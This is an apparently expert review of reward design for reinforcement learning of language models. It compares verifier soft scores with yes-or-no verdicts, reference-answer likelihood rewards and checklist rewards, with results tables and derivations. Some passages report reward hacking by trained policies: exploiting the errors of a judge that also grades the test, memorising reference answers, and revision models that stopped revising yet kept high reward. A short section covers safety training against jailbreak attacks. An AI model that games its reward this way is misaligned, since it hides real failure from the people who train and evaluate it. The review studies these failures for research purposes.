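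The 2025 paper compares the rewards under REINFORCE, RLOO and REINFORCE++. All three runs normalise rewards over the whole batch, whereas GRPO normalises them within each question's group. The 2026 version adds GRPO runs, with eight answers per question because training was unstable with four.

### Verdict against soft score

The table combines the two versions and gives accuracy in per cent. Before training, the policy scored 43.4% on maths and 15.0% on exams.

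| Algorithm | Verifier | Maths, verdict | Maths, soft | Exams, verdict | Exams, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 7B | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| REINFORCE | 72B | 62.7 | 62.3 | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| RLOO | 7B | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |
| RLOO | 72B | 61.6 | 62.4 | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | 7B | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 72B | 61.6 | 61.2 | 30.3 | 28.8 |
| GRPO | 7B | 64.8 | 64.0 | 25.0 | 30.3 |
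| GRPO | 72B | 63.9 | 63.3 | 25.5 | 27.0 |

On maths, models trained with the two rewards score within 0.8 points of each other, and binary verdicts give the higher score in seven of the eight rows. On exams, soft scores do better in six rows, and by an average of 2.1 points over all eight. The largest gain, 5.3 points, is under GRPO with the 7B verifier.

With 6,000 exam questions in the test set, the standard error of a difference between two policies is about 0.8 points, so the leads of 3.7 points and more are too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. But training runs also vary, and Su and colleagues give one result per setting. Two comparisons in their data suggest that this variation is large. REINFORCE and REINFORCE++ are nearly the same algorithm once both use batch normalisation, yet verdicts from the 72B verifier gave 26.6% under one and 30.3% under the other. RLOO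 with the 7B verifier's verdicts reached 30.8% after 20,000 questions in a separate experiment on the amount of training data, but only 28.1% after 30,000 questions in the main experiment. That 2.7-point gap is larger than soft scores' 1.9-point lead in that row.

So each row is weak evidence on its own, but the pattern across rows is harder to dismiss. The 2026 version extends it by repeating the RLOO runs with two other starting models, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Soft scores lead in all four exam comparisons, by 0.8 to 4.8 points, and three of the four maths comparisons are again level. In the fourth, DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 23.1% after training on the 7B verifier's verdicts and 40.6% after training on its soft scores, while both rewards from the 72B verifier gave nearly 50%. The 7B verifier evidently misled this policy, more with its verdicts than with its soft scores.

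### Results that need relabelling

In 2026, Su and colleagues wrote that soft scores were consistently better than yes-or-no verdicts on exam questions. Their new table of exam results supports this, but it omits REINFORCE++, the only algorithm with which soft scores had previously tied or lost. They also report a gain of 2.2 to 5.0 points in the text, but the gains in the table range from 1.5 to 5.3.

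The headline gain of 7.0 points over a rule-based reward combines the effects of two changes. With REINFORCE, training on the rule's yes-or-no verdicts gave 24.2% on exams, training on the 7B verifier's verdicts gave 27.3%, and training on the verifier's soft scores gave 31.2%. So 3.1 points came from using a better grader, and 3.9 came from using its probabilities instead of its verdicts.

The experiment on training data compares a 7B verifier with a rule, changing only the grader at each data size. As the number of training questions rose from 20,000 to 100,000, exam accuracy climbed from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier and fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule. In the introduction to their 2025 paper, Su and colleagues credit soft rewards with scaling better. But both graders in this experiment gave yes-or-no verdicts, so the results are good evidence for using a learned verifier but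 don't show whether soft scores help.

The results on two further datasets are labelled inconsistently. NaturalReasoning and WebInstruct take their reference answers from language models and web pages. Under RLOO, the 7B verifier reached 39.8% on NaturalReasoning, against 29.4% for the rule, and 44.0% on WebInstruct, against 33.9%. The 2025 text attributes these figures to yes-or-no verdicts, but the 2026 text attributes them to soft scores. Even if the later label is right, the comparison changes both the grader and the type of reward.

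### Word overlap as a soft score

In 2025, Su and colleagues also tried a soft score that needs no model. It divides the number of words the response and the reference share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The binary version checks whether the reference appears in the response.

The overlap score did much worse. Depending on the algorithm, policies trained with it scored 41.7% to 46.2% on maths, compared with 56.5% to 58.5% for the verdict, and 16.6% to 21.4% on exams, compared with 24.2% to 26.3%. Under REINFORCE, it left the policy worse at maths than before training.

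Su and colleagues suggest that extra words lower the score of correct answers. For the question about compliments, "The activity belongs to self-awareness guidance" is correct and shares two words with the reference out of six distinct words between them, which gives 0.33. "Self-awareness training" is wrong but shares one out of three, so it gets the same score, even though the verdict separates the two answers. The 2026 version drops the overlap score, but the example still shows that a finer scale helps only if the extra detail tracks correctness.

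### Do soft scores help because they are cautious?

Su and colleagues explain their results by the verifier's confidence. They argue that maths answers are easy to match, so the verifier is nearly certain and the soft and binary rewards coincide. In their account, soft scores help with exam answers, which are more ambiguous, because these scores are "more conservative".

The scores from maths training support the explanation for maths. An appendix to the 2026 version sorts 3,000 of these soft scores by size. About 74% are below 0.1 and 17% are 0.9 or higher. The text gives the share in between as 9.8%, but the listed counts add up to 8.9%. If the outer scores are treated as exactly 0 and 1, coin flips account for only about a tenth of the variance of a sampled verdict, compared with 40% in the worked example of eight answers. The share would be higher if many of the outer scores are some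 way from 0 or 1. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), which trains planners on a mix of a judge's score and success in execution, proves that in the extreme case where the judge scores every answer in a group the same, its score adds nothing to the ranking from execution.

The explanation for exams, that soft scores are more conservative, is weaker. A sampled verdict gives the same reward on average as the soft score, so the soft score varies less but is no more cautious. If the verifier instead always gave its more likely verdict, soft scores would be lower than binary rewards for answers scored above 0.5 and higher for answers scored below it, so they would be conservative only for the higher-scoring answers.

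If ambiguity caused the gains, they should also be largest in the subjects where the verifier is least reliable. Across the six comparisons in the 2026 exam table, the average gain is 3.9 points in the humanities, 3.5 in social sciences, 3.3 in science and engineering and 2.7 in applied sciences such as medicine. But when people checked 500 verdicts, they agreed with the 72B verifier least in applied sciences, where the gain was smallest, and most in the humanities. This doesn't support the explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because the check covered only 21 humanities answers and a verifier can disagree with people without being uncertain.

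A simpler explanation is that soft scores remove the noise of sampling a verdict, which also makes the useful part of the update larger after normalisation. Averaging several sampled verdicts per answer would test the effect of the noise, and trying several learning rates would test the effect of the larger update. Su and colleagues used one learning rate throughout.

### When the verifier's probabilities are too low

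Using probabilities also creates a risk that verdicts avoid. The 2026 version tests soft scores from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not been fine-tuned as a verifier. When trained on these scores, the policy fell from 15.0% on exams to 10.9% under REINFORCE and 0.3% under RLOO. With the 72B verifier's soft scores, it exceeded 30% in both cases. Su and colleagues suspect that small models assign low probabilities to correct answers even when their verdicts would be right.

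Underconfidence alone can't explain a fall to 0.3%, because uniformly low scores would teach the policy little and leave it near 15%. A few wrong answers may have received high scores. If most correct answers score close to 0, those few errors dominate the update.

GRPO fits this account because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges small differences between low scores. With the same untuned verifier, GRPO reached 27.1%, about the same as the 27.0% it reached with the 72B model. It also used eight answers per question instead of four, so the division may not be the only cause. Still, this is the clearest sign in these experiments that GRPO can make use of badly scaled probabilities.

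### The judge that also marks the test

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct grades every test answer with the prompt used in training. It is also one of the two verifiers and the teacher of the other. The 72B verifier's soft score is therefore almost exactly the policy's expected grade on the test. If the policy finds a form of answer that this model wrongly accepts, its reward and its test result both rise.

Su and colleagues found that the judge agreed closely with GPT-4o, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 on maths and 0.88 on exams (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). In the check of 500 answers, the judge agreed with people 92.9% of the time, and its 7% error rate is larger than any lead in the table. The comparison is still fair if the errors favour both policies equally. But a policy that has learned more from the judge may also have learned more of its mistakes, which would favour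 whichever reward trains more effectively.

The 2026 version adds public benchmarks such as MATH500 and GPQA. On these, the policy trained on the 7B verifier's soft scores beat the one trained on rule-based rewards by 1.0 point in maths and 2.3 points on general questions. The paper doesn't compare these results with those of a policy trained on the same verifier's yes-or-no verdicts.

### Expected scores and ties

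The probability of yes is the simplest case of an expected score. A judge that rates answers from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each rating, and the usual practice is to keep only the most likely one. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that this discards information and proposes using the expected score instead. Suppose a judge puts 60% on a rating of 4 for two answers, with the other 40% on 5 for the first and on 1 for the second. The usual practice gives both answers a 4, but their expected scores are 4.4 and 2.8.

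Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, apply this to the work of software agents. They ask a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for ratings on a 20-step scale, take the expected rating, and average it over several criteria and repeated evaluations. In one example, they had the judge compare two attempts to speed up a database query, only one of which was correct, and repeated the comparison 100 times.

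| Score | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely rating, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected rating, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected rating, 20 steps | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The expected rating removes the ties but introduces errors. In a group of two, where GRPO uses only the sign of the difference, the most likely rating would produce 12 correct updates per 100 comparisons and no harmful ones, while the expected rating on the same scale would produce 69 correct and 31 harmful ones. The average push towards the correct attempt, divided by its standard deviation, is 0.37 for the most likely rating and 0.41 for the expected rating, so on this pair breaking the ties increases the noise by almost as large a factor as the signal. The ratio is higher on the 20-step scale, at 0.64.

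These 88 ties are also far from typical, because they come from one pair that was unusually hard for the judge to separate. Across pairs of attempts on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 26.7% of single comparisons were ties. Averaging 16 ratings cut that to 5.5% and made the discrete judge about as accurate as a single expected rating.

Most of the results in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* concern choosing between finished answers. GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks with one attempt and 86.5% when the verifier chose among five, where perfect choices would have given 92.1%. On pairs of robot videos, the expected rating from a single evaluation identified the better one 81.5% of the time, compared with 70.8% for the discrete judge. Here the verifier only ranks existing answers, whereas in training the policy can drift towards answers that the verifier misjudges.

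The paper's one GRPO experiment is much more modest. Kwok and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MATH in groups of 16 and added the verifier's preference, with a weight of 0.1, to the usual reward for correctness and format. Over three seeds, the model reached a given accuracy in about 10% fewer steps. The verifier's score supplements an exact check, and no run used a discrete judge in the verifier's place, so the gain doesn't show that expected ratings train better than discrete ones.

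### A safety judge under GRPO

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) compares a judge model's probability with its yes-or-no verdict as the reward under GRPO. It trains chat models to resist harmful requests, a task with no reference answers. With the probability as the reward, the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a standard test set, fell to 4.0% and 15.3% in the two results reported for Llama. On Qwen, it fell to about a fifth of its starting value. Converting the same judge's probabilities into verdicts weakened the effect, and the paper recommends keeping the probability.

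A model can also resist attacks by becoming less useful to everyone. All 15 Llama checkpoints trained on the probability alone lost to the original model on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. Adding a reward for helpfulness raised Llama's win rate to 59.4% and 53.2%, but Qwen stayed below its starting point.

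## The probability of the reference answer as the reward

Su and colleagues took their soft score from a separate verifier. Another family of methods uses no verifier and computes the score from the policy itself. After the policy reasons about a question, the trainer puts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would go. The reward for the reasoning is the probability the policy gives to that reference answer. Suppose the reference answer is 6. The policy might give "6" a probability of 0.98 after reasoning that ends with six apples left, but only 0.02 after a slip that leaves seven.

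The score takes little compute, because it only requires running the policy over the reference answer. It is also available for questions whose answers no rule can check. But it rates the reasoning by how likely it makes one particular wording of the answer, and the network that computes it is the one being trained.

Most reference answers have several tokens. Let p_i be the probability of the i-th token, given the question, the policy's reasoning and the earlier tokens of the reference answer. The methods differ mainly in how they combine these probabilities. The last two columns use an example from *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025).

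| Reward | Formula | Value for 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | Value for 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | p_1 × … × p_n | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
| Average probability | (p_1 + … + p_n) / n | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Log-probability | ln p_1 + … + ln p_n | −5.07 | −3.46 |

### VeriFree and JEPO

VeriFree, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses the product, the policy's chance of giving exactly the reference answer, as a less noisy stand-in for an exact-match verdict. For reasoning z, reference answer y* and reward R = π(y* | x, z), the update is

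R × ∇ log π(z | x) + R × ∇ log π(y* | x, z)

The first term makes the reasoning more likely. In practice, Zhou and colleagues subtract the average reward of the other attempts from the R in this term. The second term trains the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning. It appears because the policy is also the scorer, so changing the policy changes the reward.

Zhou and colleagues trained on about 61,000 questions, all with answers shorter than seven tokens. They compared VeriFree with training on verdicts from a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, VeriFree scored 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and verifier training scored 65.9%. With a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, VeriFree scored 46.9% and verifier training 47.0%. The verifier runs also penalised bad formatting and answers of the wrong length, so the type of reward was not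 the only difference.

*Checking the Checkers* describes relying on one wording of the reference answer as a tradeoff: it avoids the wrong answers that a model verifier accepts, but brings in exact match's problem of rejecting correct ones. Adding equivalent answers to the references helped VeriFree only slightly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) keep the policy's written answer and score how probable the reference answer is given that answer, so an answer that matches the reference in meaning but not in wording can still earn a high reward.

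JEPO, the method in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, uses the log-probability of the reference answer as the reward. An average of logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average, so the expected reward is a lower bound on the log of the policy's overall chance of producing the reference answer. JEPO tightens the bound by averaging the probabilities over several attempts before taking the logarithm.

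The simplest version of JEPO has this update:

ln R × ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y* | x, z)

Here the second term has full weight however bad the reasoning is. Zhou and colleagues object that this teaches the policy to ignore its own reasoning. For example, if the reasoning ends with seven apples but the reference answer is 6, the term still pushes the policy to answer 6. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* reports a similar problem with short maths answers, which the policy memorised when the second term had a large weight. The weights that worked for short answers were between 0 and 0.01, while longer answers needed a weight of about 1.

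### RLPR's average

RLPR uses the average probability:

r = (1/n) × (p_1 + … + p_n)

In Yu and colleagues' example, the two sets of token probabilities differ by 0.04 on one token, perhaps because the policy gave more probability to a synonym. The products of the probabilities differ fivefold, but their means differ by less than 3%.

GRPO cancels any factor that a whole group shares, so a fivefold difference isn't harmful in itself. The harm comes when one unlikely token outweighs the others in the product. For example, one attempt might give the reference tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9, and another 0.05, 0.3 and 0.9. The second has the higher product (0.0135 against 0.0081), but the first has the higher mean (0.60 against 0.42).

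Averaging the token probabilities also has a drawback, because the mean is no longer the probability of a correct answer. Each p_i is conditioned on the earlier reference tokens, so later tokens can be easy to predict even after bad reasoning. If only the first of ten tokens depends on the reasoning, the rewards for good and bad reasoning can differ by at most 0.1. When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it enlarges both that difference and the noise from the other nine tokens.

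Yu and colleagues also correct for answers that the policy finds probable without reasoning. They compute the same average with no reasoning, r′, and use

reward = r − r′, clipped to lie between 0 and 1

Under GRPO, subtracting r′ has no effect by itself, because r′ is the same for the whole group. Clipping does have an effect, because it gives a reward of 0 to every attempt whose reasoning lowered the average. Removing the correction lowered the score by 2.7 points on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, and by 2.4 on Minerva, a maths benchmark.

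Soft scores rarely tie, so RLPR can't rely on skipping groups whose rewards are all equal. Instead, it drops prompts whose rewards have a low standard deviation, with a threshold that follows a moving average of the standard deviations seen in training. This also keeps GRPO from dividing by the smallest standard deviations. Training without the filter lowered the two scores by 2.9 and 1.4 points.

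The choice of average mattered far more. Using sequence likelihood as the reward lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 33.5% on TheoremQA and from 56.5% to 34.2% on Minerva, both below the untrained model's scores. VeriFree limits this loss by excluding long answers.

### RLPR against verifiers

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside maths, with eight attempts per question. These are its average scores on seven benchmarks:

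| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.9 |
| VeriFree, as rerun by Yu and colleagues | 49.4 |
| General Reasoner, verdicts from a 1.5B verifier | 52.0 |
| Verdicts from a rule | 52.6 |
| RLPR | 53.6 |

RLPR's headline comparison is its 1.6-point lead over General Reasoner, but that is another group's model. The closest control is the run trained on rule-based verdicts, which used the same settings apart from the filter, and RLPR led it by only 1.0 point. The lead over rule-based runs was 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B, but those rule-based runs had no filter and took one gradient step per batch, while RLPR took four.

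RLPR may also have done better because the rule graded responses to these questions poorly. Yu and colleagues had people mark eight responses to each of 50 general questions, then measured how often each grader ranked a correct response above a wrong one, counting ties as half. *Checking the Checkers* summarises the results as 0.61 for the rule, 0.69 for the model verifier and about 0.90 for the average probability. The measure somewhat favours soft scores, because binary verdicts produce many ties, but a gap this large probably reflects real errors by the verifiers.

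Training on binary verdicts, made by applying a cut-off to the same average probabilities, would show whether the gain came from the better grader or from the soft scores. Choosing the cut-off would be hard, because an average of 0.6 can be high for one reference answer and low for another. On maths questions, where the rule-based checker was reliable, Yu and colleagues added the average probability to the checker's verdict. The score on TheoremQA rose from 44.8% to 48.8%, but the score on Minerva fell from 50.0% to 49.0%.

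### Four rewards on the same maths problems

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen, on two sets of maths problems, MATH and DeepScaleR. They used RLOO, which doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the runs that rewarded correctness, a correct answer earned 100, a wrong but readable one 10, and an unreadable one 0, so the reward was almost binary.

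They measured accuracy with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, and with sampling, which draws tokens according to their probabilities. They also measured perplexity on the reference answers, which is 1 if the policy is certain of every token and 10 if it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The accuracies below are averages over the four pairs of model and dataset, and the perplexities are ranges.

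| Reward | Group size | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 4 | 39.8 | 35.8 | 6.6–19.7 |
| Probability | 4 | 39.9 | 35.4 | 5.9–19.9 |
| Average probability | 4 | 39.8 | 30.5 | 2.2–8.0 |
| Log-probability | 4 | 39.4 | 26.5 | 2.0–2.8 |
| Verdict | 32 | 41.4 | 41.0 | 8.3–34.9 |
| Probability | 32 | 42.8 | 40.0 | 5.9–15.3 |
| Average probability | 32 | 42.8 | 34.1 | 2.0–3.7 |
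| Log-probability | 32 | 42.6 | 30.7 | 1.6–2.3 |

Greedy accuracy averaged 15.6% before training and rose substantially with all four rewards. With groups of four, the rewards produced similar final accuracy. With groups of 32, the three soft scores produced accuracy 1.2 to 1.5 points higher than binary correctness did, mostly because of Llama's results on DeepScaleR. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that every likelihood-based reward beat binary correctness at this group size, but for Qwen on DeepScaleR, log-probability reached 37.9% and binary correctness 38.3%. Each result is an average of only two runs.

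Under exact match, verdicts and the plain probability both serve to raise sampled accuracy, and the probability gives a less noisy gradient. Yet it led to slightly lower sampled accuracy at both group sizes. Removing the noise of the final answer evidently made little difference here, perhaps because most of the noise came from sampling the reasoning.

### Why 0.01 and 0 differ only on a log scale

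Policies trained on probability and log-probability rewards differ much more clearly in perplexity than in greedy accuracy. If a policy's reasoning has led it to a wrong answer, and the probability it gives the correct one falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, a probability reward drops by only 0.0099. A log-probability reward drops by 4.6, as much as if the probability had fallen from 1 to 0.01, and it goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches 0. A probability reward therefore barely penalizes a policy for becoming certain of its wrong answers, while a log-probability reward forces it to keep some probability on every plausible answer.

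This caution lowers sampled accuracy. A policy whose reasoning gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.001 the other half would answer correctly 45% of the time. A policy whose reasoning always gives it 0.1 would answer correctly 10% of the time. But their average log-probabilities are −3.5 and −2.3, so log-probability rewards favour the second policy. In the experiments, the policies kept some probability on alternative answers, which led to wrong answers under sampling. Greedy decoding avoids these errors as long as the correct answer remains the most probable.

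The choice between these rewards hardly matters to someone who only uses the most probable answer. When answers are sampled, models trained with the log-probability reward score about ten points lower than those trained on verdicts. Log-probability is the better choice when the probabilities will be used, although perplexity against one reference wording also penalises confidence in another equally correct answer.

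A trainer can also avoid choosing between probabilities and log-probabilities by ranking the responses in each group, because both scales always give the same ranking. NOVER, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) places in the same family, ranks the responses in each group by perplexity.

### Long answers and disappearing reasoning

The plain probability fails as a reward when references are long. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trained on mathematical proofs and on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with mostly long answers, using groups of four. Llama started with a perplexity of 3.62 on the proofs, so a typical 100-token proof had a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶. Llama learned nothing from rewards this small, and its perplexity stayed at 3.62. Training with average probability lowered it to 3.05, and training with log-probability lowered it to 3.04, the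 same as supervised training on the reference proofs.

But the log-probability runs matched supervised training by dropping the reasoning. Llama's reasoning on the proofs shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, including format markers. The average-probability runs also ended with almost no reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a likely cause in the models before this training. Among attempts at the same question, longer reasoning tended to make the reference answer less probable, so training favoured short reasoning from the start.

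They tried to prevent this with a stronger KL penalty and a penalty for short reasoning. Both kept the reasoning longer but made the reference answers less probable. Training the model beforehand to answer after reasoning kept 100 to 200 tokens of reasoning but did not improve on supervised training. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, however, reports that JEPO beat supervised training on proofs, with much longer training and larger batches.

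On maths problems with short answers, reasoning trained with log-probability rewards got shorter early in training, then returned to its earlier length. It didn't get shorter with binary correctness rewards or with the plain probability as the reward, and RLPR's responses grew steadily longer. Scoring the reference answer therefore doesn't inevitably cause reasoning to collapse.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, reach a different conclusion about long answers. They trained models with GRPO to revise scientific paragraphs and answer medical questions, then compared the results with the untrained model's. Average probability won 54.3% of comparisons on revision and 52.3% on medicine, while average log-probability won 49.5% and 48.0%, no better than the untrained model. (They label average log-probability as VeriFree's reward, although VeriFree uses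 the probability itself.)

Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured perplexity, which log-probability rewards target directly, while Xu and colleagues assessed the text that the policies wrote. Xu and colleagues blame tokens that are improbable because of their style. A negligible change in such a token's probability can move its logarithm from −4 to −25, which outweighs the contribution of the tokens that depend on the reasoning.

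They estimate that only 2% to 3% of the tokens in a long reference typically depend on the reasoning, so even averaging the probabilities of all the tokens dilutes the signal. Their own reward gives more weight to the tokens whose probability varies most between attempts at the same question. It raised the win rates to 57.8% and 54.2%. On FinQA, which has short financial answers that a program can check, it reached 67.1%, compared with 69.0% for a binary correctness reward.

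### When the policy scores itself

In most of these methods, the current policy computes the score, so the same reasoning can receive a higher reward later in training. The policy may have become better at inferring the answer from the reasoning, or it may have learned the reference answer. The score still depends on a fixed reference answer, whereas a policy that grades itself with yes or no can learn to say yes to every answer.

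VeriFree and JEPO use the second term to account for the changing score in their updates. Kwiatkowski and colleagues do the same and, like JEPO, add a KL penalty of 0.001 on maths problems. RLPR treats the score as a fixed number and has neither the second term nor a KL penalty. It also applies the reward to the answer that the policy wrote, even though the score doesn't depend on that answer. On average, this teaches the policy nothing about which answer to write and only adds noise, so RLPR's learning signal goes to the reasoning.

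The policy can't copy the reference answer into its reasoning, because the trainer inserts the answer only afterwards. It can still memorise the answer over repeated training, as JEPO's policies did. RLPR's correction offers some protection, because a memorised answer is probable even without reasoning. The difference r − r′ then stays close to zero for every attempt, and the filter will tend to drop the prompt.

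Xu and colleagues take their scores from a reference policy instead of the current one, so the scorer doesn't change with each update. But policies can still exploit a stable scorer. On the revision task, some stopped making revisions and still earned high rewards, because the score measured how well the reasoning predicted the reference revision and didn't require the policy to write one. Xu and colleagues therefore check the written answers against a few yes-or-no requirements and discard groups that fail. With this check, the win rate on revision rose from 57.8% to 61.6%.

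## Checklists graded item by item

When a task has no reference answer, a trainer can split the instruction into requirements and check each one. For example, "Write exactly three bullet points about Paris. Do not use the word travel" becomes three yes-or-no questions: are there exactly three bullet points, is each about Paris, and is the word absent? An answer that meets two of the three requirements earns 2/3 instead of 0. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used such scores to rank answers for preference tuning. *Soft-SVeRL*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Cohere, uses them as rewards under GRPO.

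Its experiments use instructions that programs can check exactly, an advantage most studies of soft scores lack. The test therefore doesn't depend on a language model's opinion, unlike the one on Su and colleagues' exam questions.

### How an instruction becomes a reward

The training set has 56,339 prompts, each with one or more constraints such as a length limit or a required keyword. The constraints come from the same 25 types as those in IFEval, a test of 541 prompts that a program marks. In the main runs, training used neither the program nor the list of true constraints. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist for each prompt in advance, usually with five to eight questions. During training, a judge model read the instruction, the answer and one question at a time, and replied yes or no. With K questions, the reward is

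reward = (number of yes replies) / K

The soft score is therefore an average of verdicts on parts of the task, and the judge's probabilities play no role.

The policy was Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, trained in groups of eight without a KL penalty. The judges were GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, two open-weight models from OpenAI. These are the scores after 500 steps, in per cent:

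| Reward | IFEval | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.9 | 87.6 |
| Checklist, 20B judge | 84.2 | 89.6 |
| Checklist, 120B judge | 85.0 | 90.2 |
| Exact rules | 88.9 | 87.8 |

The checklists produced about three quarters of the gain that exact rules did. The 0.8-point difference between the two judges means little, because a score near 85% on 541 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Cohere also tried several learning rates and reported the best run for each setting.

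### Less noise, but credit for incomplete answers

A single yes-or-no judgment has a variance of at most 1/4. The average of K independent judgments has a variance of at most 1/(4K), so using four judgments lowers the maximum from 0.25 to 0.0625.

A drawback of grading item by item is that incomplete answers earn a reward. Suppose that two of eight answers meet all four items on a checklist, three meet three items and three meet two. With a perfect judge, the mean reward is 0.72, so an answer that misses one item scores above the mean, at 0.75. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of +0.16. If only answers that met all four items earned a reward, its advantage would be −0.58.

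*Soft-SVeRL* works out when the reduction in noise is worth this bias. It defines the ideal reward as 1 for an answer that meets every checklist item and 0 for any other. It then compares the checklist score with a single judgment of the whole answer, using the mean squared error between the update each gives and the update the ideal reward would give. For any given answer, the error in the update is proportional to the error in the reward, so it is enough to compare the errors in the rewards.

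The comparison needs these quantities:

- q is the chance that the single judgment rejects a wrong answer.
- q' is the chance that the judge says no to an item the answer fails.
- p' is the chance that it says yes to an item the answer meets.
- α' = p' + q' − 1 is how much more often the judge says yes to a met item than to a failed one.
- Δ is the share of items that a wrong answer meets.

The single judgment gives a wrong answer 1 with probability 1 − q and 0 otherwise. Since the ideal reward is 0, its mean squared error is 1 − q. The average checklist reward for the same answer is

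Δ × p' + (1 − Δ) × (1 − q') = 1 − q' + α'Δ

The checklist's mean squared error is the square of this average plus the variance. If the judgments are independent, the checklist is therefore at least as accurate whenever

(1 − q' + α'Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q

For correct answers, it is enough that the judge recognises a met item at least as reliably as it recognises a correct answer.

### The condition with measured values

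Cohere measured these rates by comparing the judges' replies with the exact rules. GPT-OSS-120B had q = 0.709, q' = 0.712 and α' = 0.572. With K = 4, the condition becomes

(0.288 + 0.572Δ)² + 0.0625 ≤ 0.291

This holds for Δ up to about 0.33, so it covers a wrong answer that meets one item in four but not one that meets two in four. A longer checklist doesn't extend the result to a wrong answer that meets half the items, because the squared average alone is 0.33, which is above 0.291. The limit on Δ never exceeds 0.44, however long the list.

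Using the exact variance instead of its upper bound gives the full picture for four items:

| Items met | Average checklist reward | Checklist error | Single-judgment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (correct) | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The checklist is much more accurate for correct answers and much less accurate for near misses. Even a perfect judge would score near misses inaccurately, because an answer that meets three items would get a reward of 0.75, for an error of 0.56.

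Mean squared error is a stricter standard than GRPO needs, however, because subtracting the group mean removes any error that all the answers share. The gap between the rewards of correct and wrong answers, relative to the noise, matters more. With four items, a correct answer averages 0.14 more than one that misses an item, which is about 0.8 standard deviations of the noise. The single judgment accepts 55% of correct answers and 29% of wrong ones, a gap of 0.55 standard deviations. So the checklist is better at separating even near misses from correct answers, although near misses fail the theorem's condition. This advantage shrinks as checklists grow, because one missed item changes the average less, and with these rates it disappears at about nine items. The calculation assumes that the single judgment accepts near misses no more often than other wrong answers, which probably makes the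 single judgment look better than it is.

The other doubtful assumption is that the judge's errors on different items are independent, since a judge that likes an answer may approve all of its parts. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.26 between a judge's errors on different traits of the same essay, though the figure depends heavily on how the scores are calibrated. If checklist errors were equally correlated, four judgments would cut the variance by a factor of 2.2 instead of 4. The limit on Δ would fall from 0.33 to 0.24, just too low for an answer that meets one item in four.

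Using a different judge for each item might not help much. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges would. A checker can also make the same error on several answers in a group. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's errors on eight answers to the same maths prompt, though differences in difficulty between prompts may explain part of it.

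### Better checklists or better judges

Cohere separated the effects of checklists and judges by varying each while holding the other fixed. The runs used checklists from either the untrained policy or DeepSeek-R1, or the true constraints stored with the training data. The table gives IFEval scores after 200 steps.

| Checklist | 20B judge | 120B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the untrained policy | 75.1 | 81.0 |
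| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| True constraints | 85.9 | 86.6 |

Exact rules reached 87.2 after the same number of steps. With the 20B judge, replacing the policy's checklists with the true constraints added 10.8 points. With the policy's checklists, replacing the 20B judge with the 120B one added 5.9 points. The larger judge made less difference when the checklists were good, adding 1.6 points with DeepSeek-R1's checklists and 0.7 with the true constraints.

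A checklist can omit a constraint, combine two requirements in one question, or add a requirement that isn't in the instruction, such as "Is the response engaging?" Even if the judge answers such a question correctly, the resulting reward may steer the policy away from the task.

The true-constraint runs also show that a judge's errors can have little effect. In Cohere's measurements, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly approved 29% of the failed items, but training on its judgments came within 0.6 points of training on exact rules. If the errors are mostly random, they slow learning without changing its direction. This fits the view that the theorem's standard is too strict for GRPO.

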